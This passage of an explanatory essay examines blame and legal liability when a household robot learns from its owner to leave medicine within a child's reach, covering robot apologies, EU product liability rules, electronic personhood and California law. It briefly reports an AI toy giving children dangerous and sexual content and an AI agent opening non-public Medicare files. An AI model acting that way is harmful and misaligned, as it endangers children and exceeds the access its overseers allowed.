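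The owner of the cupboard is in a similar position. She was there, she could have closed the door, and everyone can understand what she did wrong. The engineer who chose 0.9 and 0.1 for the learning rule is far away, and his mistake takes a page of arithmetic to explain. Stedtler and Leventi mention research suggesting that people spread praise over many contributors but concentrate blame on a few, which would leave her with even more of the blame. But *The Accountability Horizon* cites work by Noh in which ordinary people did distribute responsibility across a network of humans and machines.

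Teachers may also blame themselves too much. Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay (2021), in *The Effects of a Robot's Performance on Human Teachers*, had people teach a robot three tasks. The researchers had decided beforehand whether the robot would succeed, so the teaching did not affect the result. When the robot failed, its teachers trusted it less, but they also trusted themselves less and expected other people to trust them less. An owner may therefore feel guilty about a failure she had no part in, and a company could take advantage of that guilt without lying.

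The owner's gender may also matter. Stedtler and Leventi argue that people expect women to do the work of caring and of smoothing over awkward moments, and may expect the same when a robot makes mistakes. On their account, people blame a woman who doesn't step in to help a faulty robot but praise a man who does. They call for experiments to test this argument. In the cupboard case, for example, a daughter who looks after her father might get more blame for the open door than a son would.

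### Should the robot apologise?

Engineers have good commercial reasons to make a robot apologise when it has done harm. In several experiments, an apology restored some of people's trust in a robot. Stedtler and Leventi also report that people preferred robots that blamed themselves for a mistake over robots that blamed the user or the team.

Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, asks whether it is right to make a robot apologise. People who apologise normally admit that they did something wrong and are responsible for it. Today's robots can't be responsible, so a robot's apology may draw attention away from the people who are. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted hate speech, the company apologised rather than the chatbot, which Kureha thinks was appropriate.

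One defence is that people treat a robot's apology as a kind of fiction, like an actor's tears. Kureha doubts this, partly because people hold robots somewhat responsible, as the students did with Robovie. Fiction can also have real effects.

But Kureha doesn't want to ban robot apologies. Erica, a humanoid robot built by Japanese researchers, says sorry when it doesn't catch what someone said. Nobody behind Erica has done anything seriously wrong, and people often apologise to one another for things that aren't their fault. Some businesses in Japan even supply someone to apologise on a client's behalf. Kureha therefore judges each case by how badly the people behind the robot behaved, how far users believe the robot is to blame, and what the apology leads people to do.

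By these tests, the cupboard robot shouldn't apologise to the child or the parents. The harm was serious, and the owner and the companies all bear some responsibility. Children are also more likely to take the apology literally. Kureha discusses Jason Borenstein and colleagues' worry that a child hurt by a robot may trust it again because it promised to do better, even though nobody has repaired it. Sending the maker an automatic error report along with the apology wouldn't solve this, because the child can't tell whether anyone acted on the report.

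An explanation would be more useful than an apology. The robot could say that it stopped locking the cupboard because its owner had stopped. That is accurate but incomplete, because it leaves out the engineers who made the robot copy her, and it sounds like an accusation. Her guests might well prefer a robot that just said sorry, which is a good reason not to use customer satisfaction to choose between the two responses.

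Kureha also describes a robot bin that can't pick up litter, so it finds litter and gets people to pick it up. The cupboard robot could likewise tell the owner each evening that the door is open, then wait for her to close it. This would be less convenient than a robot that locks up by itself, but she would always know that closing the door was her job.

### Two recent cases

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of AI toys. One was Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the company FoloToy, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told the testers where to find knives, matches and pills, and discussed sexual fetishes with them. Kumma barely counts as a robot because it only talks, but it is sold for children, and answers like these could lead a child to a medicine cupboard.

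Nobody suggested that the bear was responsible for what it said, or that a family had taught it badly. FoloToy took the bear off the market and promised a safety review, and OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models for breaking OpenAI's rules. FoloToy deserved plenty of blame for putting the bear on sale without catching the problem. But OpenAI's own model had produced the words, and in suspending FoloToy, OpenAI acted more like a judge than like one of the parties responsible. FoloToy was selling the bear again before the end of the month.

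The other case involves software rather than a robot. In October 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had responded poorly after one of its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The company, not the agent, answered for what happened. A company may be able to argue that it couldn't have foreseen what its software would do, but it can't say this about its own conduct after it finds out. If the maker of the cupboard robot hears about the first poisoned child and leaves the other robots running unchanged, it can't claim that a second poisoning was unforeseeable.

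## Legal liability for a robot that learned to misbehave

The parents of the child who swallowed the pills may want somebody to pay for the hospital treatment, whether or not anyone deserves blame. A civil court can order compensation, sometimes without finding anyone at fault, but it can't send anyone to prison. The parents would sue on the child's behalf, and what they would have to prove depends on the kind of claim.

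### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

In a negligence claim, the parents must prove that someone owed the child reasonable care, failed to provide it and so caused the harm. Under California's general rule, people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the victims brought the injuries on themselves (California Legislature, 2025).

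In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a way to decide how much care is enough. Someone is careless if she leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is what the precaution would have cost, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Take the company from the earlier example, which could expect about ten of its 10,000 robots a year to learn to leave medicine within reach, and suppose that one of those ten leads to a poisoning that costs $300,000. The expected loss is $300,000 a year, or $30 per robot. A prompt that asks the owner before the robot drops a safety habit would almost certainly cost less than that, so the company would be careless to leave it out. These figures are invented, and courts rarely do the sum so openly.

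In a strict liability claim, the parents have to prove only the harm and what caused it, not that anyone was careless. Many legal systems hold keepers of dangerous animals strictly liable. If a country did the same for owners of household robots, the owner might have to pay even if she had done nothing wrong.

Product liability is usually a form of strict liability that applies only to defective products. As The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A kitchen knife isn't defective just because it cuts someone, but it is if the blade flies off the handle. The cupboard robot is a harder case because it copied its owner exactly as its engineers intended.

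### What the European Parliament proposed for trainers

In the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members of the European Parliament feared that existing law wouldn't cover robots that learn from their own experience and behave unpredictably, which is roughly what Matthias had argued about blame. In paragraph 56, they proposed that a trainer's responsibility should grow with the robot's ability to learn and the length of its training. They warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills the robot acquires by itself, and thought that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human, not a robot.

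None of this is binding. The Parliament can't propose EU legislation itself, so it asked the European Commission, which can, to draft some.

The proposal about trainers doesn't fit the cupboard case well. If the owner had set a good example for two years instead of ninety evenings, paragraph 56 would seem to make her more responsible for the accident, although the extra evenings did nothing to cause it. The proposal still has some appeal, since someone who has trained a robot for a year has probably influenced it more than someone who switched it on yesterday.

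It is also unclear whether she trained the robot to leave the cupboard open, since she never meant to teach it that. If the robot's lapse counts as self-learning, paragraph 56 doesn't settle who should pay. The company that supplied the model may have trained it for months before she got the robot, so the company could also count as a "trainer".

The resolution also contains a more useful idea, which the Parliament called a risk management approach. Whoever can reduce the risk and deal with its effects would be liable, regardless of who acted carelessly. In the cupboard case this would usually be the maker, because it can change the learning rule in every home at once.

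### Electronic persons

Paragraph 59(f), one of six options that the Parliament asked the Commission to study, was more controversial. Under this option, the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" that were themselves responsible for making good any damage they caused.

A legal person doesn't have to be human or conscious. A company can own property, owe money and defend itself in court, and lawmakers could in principle give a robot the same status without deciding whether it thinks or feels. But a robot that owes compensation needs money to pay it. The Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund that makers or owners would pay into. On the invented figures above, the fund would need about $30 per robot each year. The child's parents could claim from the fund directly, so it is hard to see what they would gain if the robot were also a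 legal person.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against electronic personhood in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that lawmakers could create electronic persons, but thought the difficulty of holding them to account outweighed any benefit. A robot has nothing of its own to lose, and people could use it to avoid liability themselves, leaving the victim to claim against a machine without assets. This worry has some basis, because one of the European Parliament's options would have limited the liability of makers and owners who paid into a fund.

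Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, which several governments had set up to keep tin prices stable. When it ran out of money in 1985, English courts held that its creditors couldn't make the member governments pay its debts, because the council was a legal person in its own right.

Limited companies carry the same risk, as supporters of electronic personality can point out, and lawmakers manage it by requiring insurance or by making the people behind a company pay if they abuse it. But limited companies also let people pool money for risky projects they might otherwise avoid. Giving a household robot legal personality has no comparable benefit, at least while insurance can serve the same purpose.

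In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter to the Commission against the idea, and the Commission never proposed it. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its position and stated in another resolution that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

### How the EU's new product rules treat learning

The EU eventually dealt with learning machines by changing its rules on defective products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. EU law generally applies this cutoff date to each unit, not each model, so two neighbours with identical robots could have different rights if one robot reached the market a few weeks earlier.

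Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet, but information doesn't. If a robot hands someone the wrong pills because its software misread a label, the victim may have a claim under the directive, but not if the mistake was in an e-book about medicines.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. The directive's recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret its binding articles. According to one, a company that builds a product capable of learning unexpected behaviour should still be liable if that behaviour does harm.

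This nearly reverses Matthias's conclusion, because the robot's unpredictability becomes part of the reason to make the manufacturer pay. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since Matthias was writing mainly about blame and the directive is about compensation. A victim must still prove a defect, and a robot isn't defective just because it learned something surprising.

Under another recital, which is relevant to the cupboard example, manufacturers must allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a user's lapses of concentration or the behaviour of children. A warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

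Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It still can, unless the defect is due to software within its control, a lack of necessary safety updates or a substantial modification that it controlled. A manufacturer has control if it can still send the product updates, which most makers of learning robots will want to do.

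Manufacturers still have one defence that might help the maker of a robot with a large neural network. They aren't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was within their control. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The maker of the simple cupboard robot could hardly use this defence, because a page of arithmetic reveals the problem. Countries may also remove the defence for some kinds of product, or keep existing laws that exclude it.

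Because victims would otherwise struggle to prove what went wrong inside a robot, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant records if the parents present enough evidence to make their claim plausible. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If the case is still too technical for the family to prove in the ordinary way after disclosure, they need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was likely to have caused the harm. The maker can then try to prove otherwise.

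### Whether teaching counts as modification

Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product can legally become its manufacturer. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system on one's own data might be such a modification, though the article is about businesses. An owner who taught her robot a bad habit might therefore worry that she had become liable for it.

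Product safety rules may define what counts as a substantial modification. Where they don't, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a hazard, change its nature or make it worse. When the cupboard robot unlearns its habit, the risk increases, but a court would have to decide whether the robot's performance had changed in the required sense or whether it was still copying its owner, as its maker designed it to do.

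Even if the owner's teaching passed both tests, she would probably not count as the manufacturer, for two other reasons. First, the modification must be outside the original manufacturer's control, and a change that the company authorises or consents to is within its control. A company that sells a robot designed to learn from its owner has presumably consented to her teaching it. Second, the person who modifies the product must then supply it or put it into service in the course of a commercial activity, which an owner who keeps the robot at home does not do. A firm that retrains used robots and sells them could well become their manufacturer.

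The rule about modification could cause more trouble for the original maker. If the maker foresaw in its risk assessment that owners would lapse, it sold a robot that it knew could unlearn a safety rule. If it didn't foresee this, the robot's new habit may be a substantial modification within the maker's control, in which case the maker can't argue that the defect arose only after the sale.

Under another recital, a product that has changed substantially through continuous learning counts as newly supplied when the change happens. This could restart the ten-year period after which a manufacturer's liability normally ends. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* adds that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules, which could therefore apply to a robot bought in 2025 that picked up a dangerous habit in 2027. A court would need to know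 when the robot's behaviour changed. For the averaging robot, it could use the evening when the estimate fell below one half, but there may be no such date for a neural network.

### National laws and a withdrawn proposal

A directive requires governments to change their laws, and people generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. Governments had until 9 December 2026 to pass laws putting this one into effect. On 3 November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with no significant progress reported in 13 countries, including France and Spain.

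That count missed two countries. Germany had published its Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), and Latvia's parliament adopted its law two days later, according to the Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline, as the Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) announced. Five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not published a draft.

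If a country misses the deadline, its courts must keep using its older law, though they should interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. A family that loses money because of the delay may be able to sue the government, but getting compensation for costs such as hospital bills would be slow.

National laws also differ in ways that would affect the parents. In Germany a court can order companies that aren't being sued to disclose evidence, so the family could get records from the model's supplier while suing only the robot's maker. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden let claimants use the easier standard of proof even when their difficulties are less than "excessive".

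The directive doesn't help the parents prove that somebody was careless, which they would need to do in a claim against the owner. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, writes that the Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, amid concern about overregulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring such rules back.

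### California's law and the Tesla verdict

In California, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a person can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 introduced this rule, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 and is now the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, was thinking of cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide", according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

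Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the ban as narrow. Defendants can still present evidence that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. The cupboard robot's maker therefore can't argue that the robot acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the robot would learn. Matthias's argument might still help the maker in a negligence case.

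Neither argument establishes how much each should pay when both user and maker are at fault. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to decide this in a case about a car. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and injuring Dillon Angulo.

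In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Total compensation came to about $129 million, so Tesla's part was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation filed a brief supporting Tesla. Its *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending when last updated in July 2026.

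The case suggests that a user's obvious carelessness doesn't necessarily protect the maker of the system he relied on from liability. But a jury's division of blame doesn't bind other courts, and the appeal may change the result. McGee also hadn't taught his car anything. A jury might blame an owner more for helping to create the fault, or less because she didn't know she was doing so.

### The cupboard case, party by party

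The robot itself can't owe the child anything, because it is settled in both the EU and California that a robot is property and not a legal person. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 went further and passed laws ruling out legal personhood for AI, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same.

The owner is at greater risk from a negligence claim than from a product liability claim. In California and most of Europe, a host who knowingly leaves pills where a small child can reach them is likely to be liable. If the owner saw the open door and went to bed, the parents have a strong case without mentioning what she taught the robot.

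Her position is much less certain if she honestly believed that the robot was still locking up. A court would ask whether a reasonable person, after ninety good evenings, would have relied on it without checking. Assembly Bill 316 applies to people who use AI, so in California she couldn't simply blame the robot, but she could argue that she had no reason to expect it to change. What the maker told her about how the robot learns would matter a great deal.

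Under the new European rules, the parents would have a good claim against the maker. The maker's best argument is that the robot wasn't defective, because it learned from its owner, as advertised. Few people would expect it to be stricter than the owner who taught it. The parents could answer that the public is entitled to expect a robot that handles medicine to stay safe around children, and that the maker should have allowed for a tired owner. The recitals favour the parents, but courts had no cases under the new rules before December 2026, so nobody knows how strict the courts will be.

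If the parents win on that point, the owner's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes the child. The same would be true if the owner's teenage son had deliberately retrained the robot, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction when a third party contributed to the harm. A court can reduce the maker's liability only if the victim, or someone the victim is responsible for, was at fault. A small child is responsible for nobody, and many legal systems treat very young children as incapable of negligence. If the owner herself had taken the wrong pills from the open cupboard, a court could reduce her compensation because she was partly at fault.

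A company also can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive, so a notice like the one in which Sony "assumes no liability" would have no effect on such a claim.

The maker could still face a claim if it programmed the robot never to open the cupboard at night, because courts must also consider the needs of the people for whom a product is intended. If the company sells the robot to households with elderly relatives, an owner's father who suffers for hours because he can't get his painkillers may have a claim of his own. Whether pain that the robot failed to relieve counts as an injury that it caused is also an open question.

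In California the parents could sue the maker for negligence, for a defective design or for failing to warn the owner. Under a 1978 decision of the state's Supreme Court, they can prove that a design is defective in two ways. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second way looks promising. Learning saves the owner some trouble, but the maker could have let the robot learn to lock the cupboard earlier without letting it learn to leave the cupboard open.

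The company that supplied the robot's model is less exposed to liability than the maker. In the EU, the manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, and software can be a component. But the supplier isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the maker's instructions. In the original case, the maker's averaging rule caused the misbehaviour, and the supplier's model may have worked perfectly. If the bad habit had formed inside the model, the supplier would find it much harder to avoid liability. American courts also tend not to hold the supplier of a sound component liable unless it took a substantial part in designing the product that failed.

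Where the family lives could make a large difference to what they actually receive. Suppose treatment and care cost 100,000, in dollars or euros, and a court values the child's pain and distress at 300,000. It finds the maker 60% at fault and the owner 40%. In California each of them can have to pay the whole cost of treatment, but only their own share of the compensation for pain and distress. The most that the family can collect from the maker is therefore

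100,000 + 0.6 × 300,000 = 280,000

They have to get the other 120,000 from the owner, and if she has neither money nor insurance, they lose it. Under the European rules, the maker owes the child the full 400,000 if national law compensates for pain and distress. The maker may then be able to recover part of it from the owner, but if she can't pay, the maker bears the loss.
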